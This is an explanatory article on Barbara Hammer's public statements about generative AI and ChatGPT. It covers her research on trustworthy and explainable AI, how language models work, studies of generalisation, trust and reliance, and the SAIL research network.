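# Barbara Hammer's public statements in Germany on generative AI and ChatGPT

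## Who is Barbara Hammer, and where has Hammer spoken about generative AI?

Barbara Hammer is a mathematician and computer scientist who holds the chair of machine learning at Bielefeld University in Germany. Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples, rather than following rules written by a programmer as older software did. Hammer studies how people can understand such programs and judge when to trust them, and what goes wrong when new data no longer resembles the examples. Since 2022 she has also addressed the public in interviews, press releases and a lecture. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, came into everyday use over the same period, after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

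### Training and research

Hammer received a diploma in mathematics from the University of Osnabrück in 1995 and a doctorate in computer science there in 1999, according to RTG CAUSE's *Prof. Barbara Hammer*, a profile on the site of a research training group. The dissertation was about learning with recurrent neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples. A recurrent network works through a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, so its summary after the tenth word depends on that word and on the summary after the ninth. Because language comes in sequences, engineers used such networks for years for translation and speech recognition. ChatGPT uses a later design, the transformer, which connects each word directly with the words before it and so doesn't have to compress them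 into one summary. Hammer's early work came before the transformer but dealt with the same underlying problem of how to learn from material in which order matters.

Hammer completed her habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in 2003 on mathematical aspects of neural networks. She was professor of theoretical computer science at Clausthal University of Technology from 2004 to 2010 and has been in Bielefeld since. *Prof. Dr. Barbara Hammer*, a profile from the Lamarr Institute, an AI research institute where she is a fellow, lists her specialities as trustworthy AI, lifelong machine learning, and the combination of symbolic with sub-symbolic representations. Researchers often call the last field neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or stored knowledge.

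Much of the work on trust concerns explainable AI, meaning methods that let people understand why a model gave a particular output. Bielefeld University's *Current Research Projects* lists a project called "Healthy distrust in explanations and AI", which ran from 2021 to 2025. The premise is that some users refuse a system even where it would help them, while others believe whatever it puts out. Hammer and a colleague, Roel Visser, set out to study how explanations could support a critical attitude between these extremes, with medicine as an example of a high-stakes field.

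A second line of research deals with data that change over time. A model trained on last year's measurements may fail on this year's if consumption, machines or people have changed since. This is called distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In Water Futures, a European-funded project that runs until 2027, the group develops explainable models for urban drinking-water systems, where conditions change. Another project, "Explaining Change", looked for algorithms that detect when a model has changed and explain the change to its users.

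Fewer of the listed projects concern generative AI. From 2021 to 2024 the group worked on an interpretable generative model of the heart and circulation, to help design a controller for implanted heart pumps. This is generative machine learning in the technical sense, but very different from a chatbot. IMPACT (2019 to 2023) was closer to daily life and examined how people talk to smart assistants and what they come to believe about the algorithms behind them. None of the listed projects has the stated aim of building a large language model. Hammer's expertise on ChatGPT comes from more than 25 years of work on the theory of neural networks, and from work on their failures in use.

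### How a large language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT runs on such models. Before training, the developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. For any stretch of text, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

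At the start, the parameters are random and the probabilities are useless. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of North Rhine-Westphalia is Düsseldorf", and the model, given everything up to "is", assigns "Düsseldorf" a probability p of 0.02. (The numbers are invented, and the name may in practice be several tokens.) The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The error here is about 3.9; if p were 0.9, it would be about 0.1. The computer works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, with many copies of the network working in parallel on different portions and combining their corrections.

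The model picks up grammar and geography to the extent that they help with the prediction, without anyone entering them by hand. This first stage produces a program that continues text but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, since the training text also contains lists of questions. The developers therefore train the model further on sample conversations, on ratings of its answers, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result.

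When a user types a request, the model calculates a probability for each possible first token of the reply. The program selects one, usually partly at random, and adds it to the text. This process repeats for each following token until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two), and so on, where each factor also depends on the user's request. Because the selection is usually partly random, the same question can lead to different answers. Many current systems generate a long stretch of working before the visible reply, or run a web search and add the results to the text the model continues.

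The basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. A false statement can be a very probable continuation, especially on a subject about which the training text contained little. In *Erklärbare KI* ("Explainable AI") (Wenke, 2026), Rolf Drechsler, a computer scientist at the University of Bremen, gives the examples of a recommended book and a scientific reference that do not exist. Specialists call such inventions hallucinations. Any single answer is also hard to explain, because it depends on a vast number of parameters, none of which has a meaning that a person could read off. This difficulty connects chatbots to explainability, Hammer's field.

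### What Hammer has said in public, and where

The earliest item dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, when four universities in the region of East Westphalia-Lippe announced SAIL, a research network on AI that stays safe and sustainable throughout its use, with Hammer as coordinator. The German press release, Paderborn University's *Land Nordrhein-Westfalen fördert Forschungsnetzwerk SAIL*, quotes her briefly twice, on the new situations in which AI fails and on the need to respect its limits from the start. The rest is the press office's description and remarks by university leaders. One of them, Angelika Epple of Bielefeld, presented the network as an alternative to the data-hungry systems of the global technology companies. Epple, not Hammer, drew this contrast, which is clearly relevant to the debate about ChatGPT that began a few months later.

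*Smart systems must become sustainable and safe* (Metzen, 2023) is an interview with Hammer about SAIL, published on Bielefeld University's news site on 26 September 2023. It is written for general readers and includes her long answers to five questions. The examples come from hospitals, care homes and factories. A bilingual research magazine from the university also lists a piece about Hammer and the life cycle of AI systems, which may be the same interview in print.

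Generative AI was the declared subject on one occasion, when the Kunstverein Bielefeld, a local art association, invited Hammer to give a lecture in German at its gallery. The lecture was called "Was kann generative KI? Chancen und Risiken" ("What can generative AI do? Opportunities and risks"). The announcement, *Lecture*, comes from TRR 318, a research centre on explainable AI in Bielefeld and Paderborn to which Hammer belongs. It is undated but places the lecture within the exhibition *AM I A MONSTER?*. Art Viewer's *AM I A MONSTER? at Kunstverein Bielefeld* says the exhibition ran from 17 February to 28 April 2024, so the lecture took place between those dates.

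The talk had some connection to the exhibition, which dealt with responsibility and guilt in a consumer society and included some works about AI. Anaïs Goupy had fed algorithms images of women from social media and old still lifes of shells, and Lenn Blaschke showed a video in which a society seems to dissolve into artificial intelligence. The audience was presumably made up of gallery visitors, who may have had no technical training. The announcement gives only the title and a short biography, without an abstract or any statement from Hammer on the topic. It is evidence that she spoke to a lay audience about the opportunities and risks of generative AI, but not of how she weighed them.

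A few weeks later, Hammer appeared at an "Applied AI Day" at the Bielefeld University of Applied Sciences (HSBI). HSBI (2024) reported on 3 June that more than 80 people attended the event, which included talks for companies and the public and an exhibition with interactive chatbots. Hammer introduced the SAIL network, and her deputy there, Axel-Cyrille Ngonga Ngomo of Paderborn, gave the talk on generative AI. He spoke about retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the language model. The press office quoted several speakers, but not Hammer.

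On 15 September 2025 the university announced an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, written by Hammer and 24 others, on how humans and machines apply what they know to new cases. The press release, *Humans and Machines Learn Differently* (Nienhaus, 2025), includes two sentences from Hammer. It also went out through the Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a service that distributes science news to the German press, where Nienhaus listed the intended readers as journalists, business, scholars, students and "all interested persons". One version includes London among the partner institutions where the other has Oxford. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reminder that a press office wrote the text around the quotations.

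Paderborn University's release *SAIL demonstrates that AI can be sustainable and responsible*, from shortly before SAIL's funding ended in July 2026, quotes Hammer once, on AI and social responsibility. The English text is a machine translation, so readers should not rely much on the exact wording. The next remark, that sustainable AI is not a "niche topic", is Ngonga Ngomo's.

The latest and most substantial item is *KI lernt anders als Menschen* ("AI learns differently from humans"), an interview that Welt der Physik published on 15 July 2026. Welt der Physik is a physics website for general readers, backed by the federal research ministry and the German Physical Society. Caroline Zhu interviewed Hammer about the research behind the 2025 article. Hammer explains the ideas in her own words, in German and with everyday examples, so the interview is better evidence of her views than any of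 the press releases.

| Date | Source | Hammer's own words | ChatGPT, chatbots or language models by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Paderborn University, launch of SAIL | Two quotations | None |
| 26 September 2023 | Metzen | Interview | None |
| February to April 2024 | TRR 318, lecture | None | None; "generative AI" in the title |
| 3 June 2024 | HSBI | None | ChatGPT, language models and chatbots, in the press office's text |
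| 15 September 2025 | Nienhaus | One quotation | None |
| 2026, before the end of July | Paderborn University, end of SAIL | One quotation | Language models, in the press office's text |
| 15 July 2026 | Welt der Physik | Interview | Chatbots, in the editors' introduction; Hammer's answers on generalisation refer to AI models in general |

Of the seven items, five contain Hammer's words and two are interviews. ChatGPT appears by name in only one of them, in the press office's wording. Most of Hammer's documented public statements are about AI in general or AI in factories and hospitals. Many may well apply to chatbots too, since chatbots are also neural networks trained on data, but anyone who applies them that way is drawing an inference and should say so.

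The list is probably incomplete. No comment by Hammer on ChatGPT has turned up from the regional newspaper *Neue Westfälische* or from the Science Media Center, which supplies journalists with expert opinion, but the archives of the broadcaster WDR or of the *Westfalen-Blatt*, Bielefeld's other daily, could hold one. Two interviews on ChatGPT with other people could easily be mistaken for hers. The *Westfalen-Blatt* published one on 7 February 2023, *Ja, das wird die Welt radikal verändern* ("Yes, this will radically change the world"; Best, 2023), with Hans Brandt-Pook, a professor of business informatics at what is now HSBI. Hammer's own research centre, TRR 318, published the other, *Technologies like ChatGPT have enormous potential to change the world*, with the sociologist Nils Klowait of Paderborn, who had asked the chatbot to program a computer game and to summarise scientific papers.

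## What does Hammer say AI models can and cannot do?

In the July 2026 interview with Welt der Physik, Hammer mainly discusses generalisation, which means correctly applying knowledge from known cases to new ones. She says people are very good at transferring what they know from one task to similar tasks, while an AI model is "very limited" in this respect. She explains the difference using planets, a pair of sunglasses and a piece of fruit as examples.

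### Planets, sunglasses and fruit

Hammer points out that a model trained on sections of the orbits of Mars and Saturn might predict these two planets' orbits correctly but fail on Earth's, which was not in the training data. In that case, the model has not generalised. She then asks whether a model that predicts well from two-dimensional observations has also learned the laws behind them, in this case Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion. This is a harder question, and correct predictions for Mars and Saturn are not enough to answer it.

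Real figures illustrate the problem, though Hammer gives none. Kepler's third law is T² = a³, where T is the length of a planet's year in Earth years and a is its average distance from the sun, with Earth's distance as 1. For Mars, a is 1.52 and T is 1.88; for Saturn, they are 9.58 and 29.5. A straight line through these two points fits both planets perfectly but predicts that Earth's year lasts about a month. A curve of the form T = c·aᵖ, with p close to 1.5 and c close to 1, also fits both and gets Earth's year right. The same data give different results because each method tends toward a certain kind of pattern when several would fit, a tendency specialists call its inductive bias.

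Hammer uses sunglasses to illustrate distribution shift. A person wearing them can usually still tell what a picture shows. An algorithm evaluating the darkened pictures would "at first" do less well, she says, because the data have shifted systematically. A computer processes a picture as a grid of brightness values. A dark lens might cut every value to a third without changing the outlines, but a model trained only on bright pictures has parameters suited to the original values. Developers can fix this by adding dark pictures to the training data or by rescaling the brightness beforehand. But somebody has to anticipate the shift, which is often the difficult part in a hospital or a waterworks.

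In her last example, Hammer says that someone who has seen a fruit once can recognise it the second time, whereas the algorithms now in wide use need very large amounts of data "for successful training". This claim is about training, which matters for whether it still holds.

### The review behind the interview

The interview was about the 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which first circulated as the preprint *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* by Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024). The article grew out of a seminar held from 5 to 8 May 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for small computer science workshops. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Generalization by People and Machines* lists 30 participants, including all 25 later authors. Hammer was one of the organisers, but VU Amsterdam's *Aligning Generalization Between Humans and Machines* (2025) credits a small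 editorial team led by Filip Ilievski with driving the work. Hammer therefore shares the paper's positions but did not necessarily write them.

In the press release by Nienhaus, Hammer says, "Our study shows that machines generalize differently than humans". The study is a perspective paper that organizes existing research and argues for a direction, though the word "study" could suggest an experiment. The group tested neither people nor models for the paper, so its conclusions are only as current as the studies it cites. Hammer describes the work correctly in the interview, where she says that they drew on findings from psychology and examined methods from AI.

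The review has three dimensions: notions of generalisation, methods for it, and ways to evaluate it. Ilievski and colleagues distinguish between the notions of generalisation as a process, a product and an operator. In the planetary example, the process leads from the observations to a rule, the product is the rule, and the operator is the rule applied on Earth. People tend to form concepts and rules that they can recombine. Statistical AI, which includes neural networks, produces probability distributions, which may fail on cases far from the training data.

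The reason for this is mathematical. Training reduces the average error over n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures the gap between them. In classical learning theory, under certain conditions, a low error on the examples usually implies a low error on new data from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, there is no general guarantee.

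The paper recommends evaluating a model by measuring how far new data lie from the training data, then looking for two kinds of error. A model undergeneralises if a harmless change, such as a different camera, disrupts its output. It overgeneralises if it answers confidently while ignoring a difference that matters, and the paper counts language models' hallucinations as this kind of error. Evaluators also have to distinguish generalisation from memory. The paper cites a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones, presumably because the older tests had leaked into its training data.

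The paper compares statistical AI with rule-based methods, which start from an explicit theory, and with instance-based methods, which compare each new case with stored ones. The grading gives no partial marks.

| Property | Statistical | Rule-based | Instance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | Yes | No | No |
| Can approximate almost any pattern | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient on large data sets | Yes | No | Yes |
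| Learns from a few samples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robust to noise and shift | No | No | Yes |
| Combines known parts in new ways | No | Yes | No |
| Handles complex data | Yes | No | No |
| Memorises training samples reliably | No | No | Yes |
| Works with explicit knowledge | No | Yes | No |
| Gives explainable predictions | No | Yes | No |

Neurosymbolic AI has no column because it tries to combine the approaches in the other columns. The paper calls this promising but lists much unfinished work. For instance, most current systems use simple forms of logic, and researchers can so far bound how much a disturbed input affects the result but cannot verify that the result is correct.

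Large language models belong in the statistical column of the paper's table, which lists statistical methods as unable to learn from a few examples. Yet the paper's text describes the models' "remarkable capabilities" for learning from a few examples in a prompt. Elsewhere the paper warns that the assumption that they generalise to entirely new tasks "remains unsubstantiated". A footnote adds that newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, generalise more strongly, so the 2025 paper left room for the results that came a year later.

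### When a doctor and a model disagree

The paper's practical concern is human-AI teams, in which a person and an AI system work on a task together and can correct each other. When a doctor and an AI system agree on a diagnosis, Ilievski and colleagues consider it enough that their outputs match, even if they reached them in different ways. But if the AI predicts tumour type 1 and the doctor diagnoses tumour type 3, as in the paper's example, the outputs alone don't show who is wrong.

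Some invented details show what is missing. Suppose the model learned from one hospital's scans, on which type 1 usually looked grainy, and a new scanner makes every image grainy. The doctor chose type 3 because the tumour is growing into neighbouring tissue. An explanation that only highlights the tumour would not help, since both relied on the same part of the image. If the explanation gave "grainy texture" as the reason, the doctor could suspect the scanner. The model might instead have detected a real sign that the doctor overlooked.

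This is why the paper calls for explanations built from concepts and relations that both humans and AI can use, and for systems that retain the correction. It also cites evidence that in many domains human-AI teams have so far done worse than the better of the two alone, so having a doctor work with the system is not in itself a safeguard.

### Do models trained on orbits find the law?

Hammer's planetary example was hypothetical, but two research groups have run very similar experiments. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions in unseen systems almost perfectly, so it generalised by Hammer's first criterion, which is success on planets outside the training data.

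The group then tested whether the model had learned the physics. Newton's law of gravitation is F = G·m₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further on a sample of true forces, had it predict the rest, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and left out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities found the correct law every time, so the task was solvable from the data.

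Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path with 10 of 450 force values filled in and asked it to supply the rest, without saying that the values were forces. Most results were poor, even though such models are trained on plenty of physics text. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well behind the best.

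The result supports and sharpens Hammer's warning, since even success on Earth would not have proved that the model had found the law. But the failure doesn't show that such networks can't find it. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the model's design. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so neighbouring positions were at first as unrelated as two random words. Liu's group used ordinary continuous numbers instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, which kept small errors from building up when the model continued an orbit.

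With these changes, the outcome depended on how much of the past the model could use. When it had 100 positions, its internal values encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). That is the content of Kepler's first law. When it had only two positions, they encoded Newton's force instead, with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions suffice in Newton's physics because, over a short interval Δt,

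next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. The version with the long past made the better predictions, so a researcher who picked the model by accuracy would have picked Kepler's ellipse over Newton's force.

Liu and colleagues studied a simplified case, a single planet around a fixed sun, and knew which quantities to look for inside the network. Within those limits, the answer to Hammer's question about Kepler's laws is yes for the ellipse, given a suitable design. The straight line and the power curve differed in the same way, because several answers fit the data and the result depended on the method's assumptions.

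### Unfamiliar games and open problems

Orbits are a narrow test, but Hammer also makes the broader claim that AI is very limited in carrying knowledge over to similar tasks. Much stronger evidence against that claim emerged in 2026. Some of it comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that use puzzles the solver has not seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best competition entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

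ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions or a stated goal, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and up to 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This is learning from little experience in an unfamiliar setting, roughly what people do well and algorithms don't in the fruit example.

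The results available when the interview appeared on 15 July favoured Hammer's view. The best verified model scored 7.78% on these games, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. But the same group showed that month how much the score depended on the way people used the models. Their software made existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier play, and plan with it. This raised the score on the public games to about 99%, with a stronger model retrying the games where the first attempt did badly.

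Hammer and her co-authors recommend a neurosymbolic approach, which is close to pairing a neural network that proposes explicit rules with a program that checks them. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) started with a system that has no neural network. That system solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at very low cost, and scored 31.53% when combined with the previous year's winning neural system, better than either alone. A related version recovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. The paper's case for joining the two approaches has held up well, but its strict division between them has held up less well, since ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning games into compact logical rules by itself.

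OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics about networks of points and lines. The conjecture is that in any network where no single line holds two parts together, one can choose closed loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them. Nobody had a proof for the model to copy, so it had to combine known steps in a new way. According to the paper's table, statistical methods can't do this. Similarly, in physics, Spektrum's *Phasenübergang* reports that AI supplied the decisive idea for a problem on which the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had worked for years.

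Proofs do have an advantage over most real tasks, because a mathematician or a program can check each step and throw out the failures. And the model that proved the conjecture did badly at simple puzzle games. OpenAI describes its puzzlement at this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The scores tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first.

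### Which of the claims still hold

Hammer's statement about training data is still correct. GPT-6 Astra may need only a few moves to understand a game, but it went through an enormous amount of training first. The fruit example is less fair than it sounds, because an adult who sees a new fruit has been looking at objects for decades. The paper likewise attributes human learning from few samples to "lifelong experience". That adult should be compared with a trained model that has one picture in its prompt, and the contrast between those two is much weaker than the one in the interview.

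Distribution shift also remains a problem, especially for a model with fixed parameters and narrow training data. The games and proofs don't test this directly. A general model was probably trained on many dark photographs, so sunglasses may not make it fail, but it would still have difficulty with whatever its training data lacked.

The unqualified claim that an AI model is "very limited" in transferring what it has learned is now too broad. The seminar's programme, which Hammer co-signed in 2024, said that progress from scaling up data and models "is hitting a limit", and that is most likely too broad as well. The programme also suggested that something was missing, which looks more accurate because recent gains came partly from preserved reasoning and explicit rules, though these work so well only on top of very large models.

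The best argument in Hammer's defense is based on the kind of AI she works on. Models in hospitals, factories and water networks often learn from one site's data, and a new sensor can cause them to make errors. Puzzle games have no measurement noise and give immediate feedback on every move, whereas a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for months. Even the best results depend on conditions that an ordinary user can't judge. At the same effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% on the same games, depending on the software around it. In the press release, Hammer herself talks about understanding how AI systems "handle the unknown" before people rely on them, and a doctor can't tell from a high average score whether today's scan is one of the exceptions.

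This is a good reply, but its claim is narrower than the one in the interview. Under the narrower claim, the best models can generalise, often very well, but nobody can yet reliably predict where they will fail.

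## How does Hammer weigh the benefits and dangers of AI?

Most of what Hammer has told the public about the dangers of AI concerns the difficulty of predicting a model's failures. If nobody can reliably predict where a model will fail, much depends on where people use it and how closely they watch it. She also names benefits, but in the sources consulted she never says outright whether they outweigh the dangers.

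| Date | Speaker | Benefits | Dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hammer, interviewed by Metzen | Medical systems that support people; data glasses that make factory work easier | Systems that fail in real use or that patients reject; neglected long-term effects |
| September 2025 | Hammer, quoted by Nienhaus | AI in everyday life; collaboration between humans and AI | Use without understanding how the systems "handle the unknown" |
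| September 2025 | 25 authors, Ilievski and colleagues | Support for "scientific discovery and decision making" | AI may "disrupt democracies and target individuals"; invented facts |
| 2020 to 2027 | Project descriptions, Bielefeld University | Better decisions about drinking water; protection of industrial plants from cyberattacks | Less human autonomy |

Only the first two rows report Hammer's own statements. The benefits for infrastructure come from descriptions of her group's projects. One project, which ended in 2023, developed software that learns how an industrial control system normally operates and reports deviations as possible attacks. The 2025 paper adds two examples from science: an AI system that can propose new biomedical hypotheses under a scientist's guidance, and a skin-cancer classifier that people can improve by editing the samples it provides. A person stays involved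 in all these cases, and Hammer sees much of the difficulty in that involvement.

### The care bed and the unknown

Hammer's most concrete example of a danger is a smart care bed that takes voice commands. In the 2023 interview with Metzen, she says that such a bed often doesn't respond to people with Alzheimer's disease because speech recognition works less well for them. She doesn't explain why it works less well, but a likely cause is that the training recordings contained few people with the disease.

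A manufacturer could miss this by looking only at the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of 100 test speakers get a response 98% of the time, and the other five, who have Alzheimer's, only 50% of the time. The average is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.956, or about 96%, which looks respectable even though speakers on a dementia ward would get a response only half the time.

This can happen without anyone attacking or misusing the bed. Hammer says more generally that the needs of people and society "often come to light only when the systems are already on the market", because developers have concentrated on technical questions in the introductory phase. She also mentions care robots that may work technically but whose current design patients don't accept. She describes a different problem in industry, where AI had been in use for longer. A company that wants to customise its products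 more has less data for each variant, and the data keep changing, yet the model still has to work.

Two years later, in the press release by Nienhaus, Hammer said that anyone who wants to integrate AI into everyday life, "whether in medicine, transportation, or decision-making", must understand how it deals with the unknown. On a strict reading, understanding has to come before use, which would make much of today's use premature. On a weaker reading, understanding has to grow along with use. The sentence doesn't specify how much understanding is enough or who should check it. The weaker reading fits Hammer's work better, since her group develops models for water networks and would have little reason to do so if she wanted to keep AI out of use until the theory was finished. But this is an inference from her projects, and she may see it differently.

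Part of the understanding is technical, in that a system should detect when a case is unfamiliar. Ilievski and colleagues explain that this is harder for models that only sort inputs into classes than for generative models in the statistical sense. A generative model can estimate p(x), the probability of an input x under the training distribution, and a very low value suggests that the input is unfamiliar. A model that only sorts inputs into classes estimates p(y|x), the probability of class y given the input. In the usual design, these probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input is, so a tumour classifier shown a photograph of a shoe will still assign all the probability to tumour types.

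For language models, the usual measure of familiarity is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th of N tokens. The perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 100 if every token had a probability of 0.01. In the second case, the text is probably of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. But a fluent falsehood can have a low perplexity, so the measure is little help against the errors that worry most chatbot users.

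### Too much trust and too little

A warning only helps if the user responds to it sensibly. Hammer co-wrote a survey on this subject, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023). The survey defines overtrust as relying on a system that is wrong, and disuse as ignoring one that is right.

The survey argues against simply trusting AI less. Suppose a system gives a doctor 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. A doctor who follows all of them makes 10 errors of overtrust. A doctor who ignores every fifth recommendation at random will, on average, ignore 2 wrong ones and 18 right ones. This reduces overtrust from 10 cases to 8 but adds 18 cases of disuse. To avoid both kinds of error, the doctor needs a reason to doubt the 10 wrong recommendations in particular.

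A change in the data can become dangerous in ordinary use. If the hospital buys a new scanner and only 60 of the 100 recommendations are right, the doctor who follows all of them now makes 40 errors, with the same habits as before.

Visser and colleagues therefore treat trust and distrust as two separate dimensions. Low trust is a lack of confidence, while high distrust means vigilance. A person can have both high trust and high distrust, using a system for its advantages while monitoring its risks. According to the survey, support for this idea is limited because most work on it has repeated common-sense assumptions instead of testing them, and researchers have studied distrust far less than trust.

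The survey also questions a common assumption in Hammer's field that explanations make people trust AI more. Experiments have given mixed results, possibly because a good explanation sometimes exposes a fault and rightly lowers the user's trust in the system. A developer who measures success by rising trust would count such an explanation as a failure.

Of all the work Hammer has signed, this comes closest to weighing benefits against dangers, because it treats an unused benefit as a fault too. But it doesn't compare the two faults. In cancer screening, ignoring a correct warning may be far worse than following a false one. In bail decisions, which the survey lists among the high-stakes uses, wrongly following the system may keep an innocent person in jail. Weighing the faults would require estimating the harm from each kind of error, separately for each use.

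### What SAIL was meant to change

Hammer's practical answer to these problems was SAIL, the network she coordinated. North Rhine-Westphalia supported it with up to 14.8 million euros for four universities over four years from August 2022. Bielefeld University's project description starts from the concern that the spread of current AI "can reduce the autonomy of humans instead of supporting it". The project's stated aims are transparency, human agency, safety and the economical use of resources over the full life cycle of a system.

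In the interview with Metzen, Hammer gives "sustainable" two meanings. A system should keep working throughout its life and serve the needs of society, and it should also conserve resources by using as little energy as possible and doing without huge amounts of data. She adds that such systems have to interact meaningfully with patients, carers and factory workers, and that computer scientists can't solve the problems alone, so SAIL included engineers, psychologists and linguists. The need for other disciplines is plausible for the care bed, since someone has to know how people with dementia speak before anyone can collect the right recordings.

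The meaning of "safe" is clearer in German. *BI.research* (2023), Bielefeld University's research magazine, printed the same interview in both languages. In the English version, Hammer says that models must function "reliably" on less and changing data. The German word is "sicher", which can mean safe, secure or certain. The university's introduction uses "sicher und robust" in German and "safely and sustainably" in English. In this interview, then, a safe system is largely one that keeps working when conditions change. That is narrower than the usual sense of AI safety, which also includes deliberate misuse and systems that escape human control.

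Hammer doesn't discuss whether the two meanings of "sustainable" can conflict, though they probably can. A system used for years has to learn from new data, and Ilievski and colleagues warn that naive updating carries a high risk of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses what it knew before. Surprisingly, the problem seems to be worse in larger language models. One remedy is to train on the old material along with the new, but this takes more computing, so keeping a system functional can use more energy. The 2026 results also showed that the models that do best on unfamiliar puzzles are very large, so doing without huge amounts of data means giving up some of that ability. SAIL's position is easier to defend for a factory, where a small model for one task may be enough, than for a general chatbot.

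One documented product of SAIL is the 2025 article on generalisation, which Nienhaus places within the network. When SAIL's four years ended in 2026, Paderborn University declared in the title of *SAIL zeigt* that AI can be sustainable and responsible. The university took part in SAIL, and the generalisation article can't support so broad a claim on its own because it doesn't test a system in use. A convincing test would be whether a voice-controlled bed still responds to patients after several years on a ward.

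### Misinformation

The statement about democracy comes from a 2025 paper that Hammer wrote with 24 others. In the abstract, Ilievski and colleagues write that recent advances, "including generative approaches", can help people make discoveries and decisions but may also disrupt democracies and target individuals. They repeat the warning in the introduction, citing only a work by Emilio Ferrara, then turn to the problem of making AI act according to human preferences. They don't explain how the disruption would happen or how likely it is. No statement on misinformation by Hammer alone was found in the sources consulted.

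The paper is more useful on unintended errors. It says that a human expert can easily catch a language model's hallucinations. This is reassuring for a doctor reading about medicine, but much less so for a voter reading about a pension reform, who usually consults a chatbot because he or she isn't an expert.

Facts can also go out of date. The paper distinguishes facts that a model may usefully memorise, such as Paris being the capital of France, from those it should not, such as Biden being the president of the United States. The statement about Biden was false by the time the article appeared in September 2025. A model that had learned it a year earlier would have misinformed its users, even though its original data was correct.

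Better generalisation would not prevent deliberate disinformation, because a model that generalised exactly as people do could still write a false story for someone who asked for one. Language models can quickly produce polished texts on any topic, which the paper lists as a strength but which is also what a propagandist needs. Making AI follow human preferences doesn't solve the problem either, because propagandists have preferences too. The paper notes that the information an AI system provides could influence what its users want. That would matter a great deal for elections, but the paper raises it as a difficulty for training and doesn't apply it to politics.

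### Schools, universities and the KI-Akademie OWL

No statement by Hammer on ChatGPT in schools, homework or examinations has turned up. A Bielefeld working paper on language models in teaching does not list her as an author. Her remarks on education in the 2023 interview are about training researchers. She tells Metzen that SAIL brings doctoral students from different disciplines and universities together in small teams, and that she finds working with them "very enriching".

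Her group helps teach a wider audience through the KI-Akademie OWL, an AI academy for the region of East Westphalia-Lippe that runs from 2024 to 2028. Bielefeld University lists Hammer with three colleagues, Ulrike Kuhl, Kathrin Lammers and Valerie Vaquet. The four universities behind SAIL run the academy with federal money and offer interactive learning formats and practical applications for businesses, educators and the general public. The subjects include AI safety, collaboration between humans and AI, and systems that need few resources. The academy's description includes no figures on how many people have taken part or what they learned.

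The survey on trust gives some idea of what such teaching could contain. Visser and colleagues report advice from research on human-robot teams for preventing overtrust: show people examples of failures, give them the system's past performance, tell them its limits, and have it signal how likely an error is. A teacher could show a chatbot's failures in an afternoon by having a class collect its mistakes on a subject the pupils know well. Whether this would make them vigilant in general, or only suspicious of that chatbot on that subject, is an open question. Hammer asks a similar question about machines.

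### Hype and loss of control

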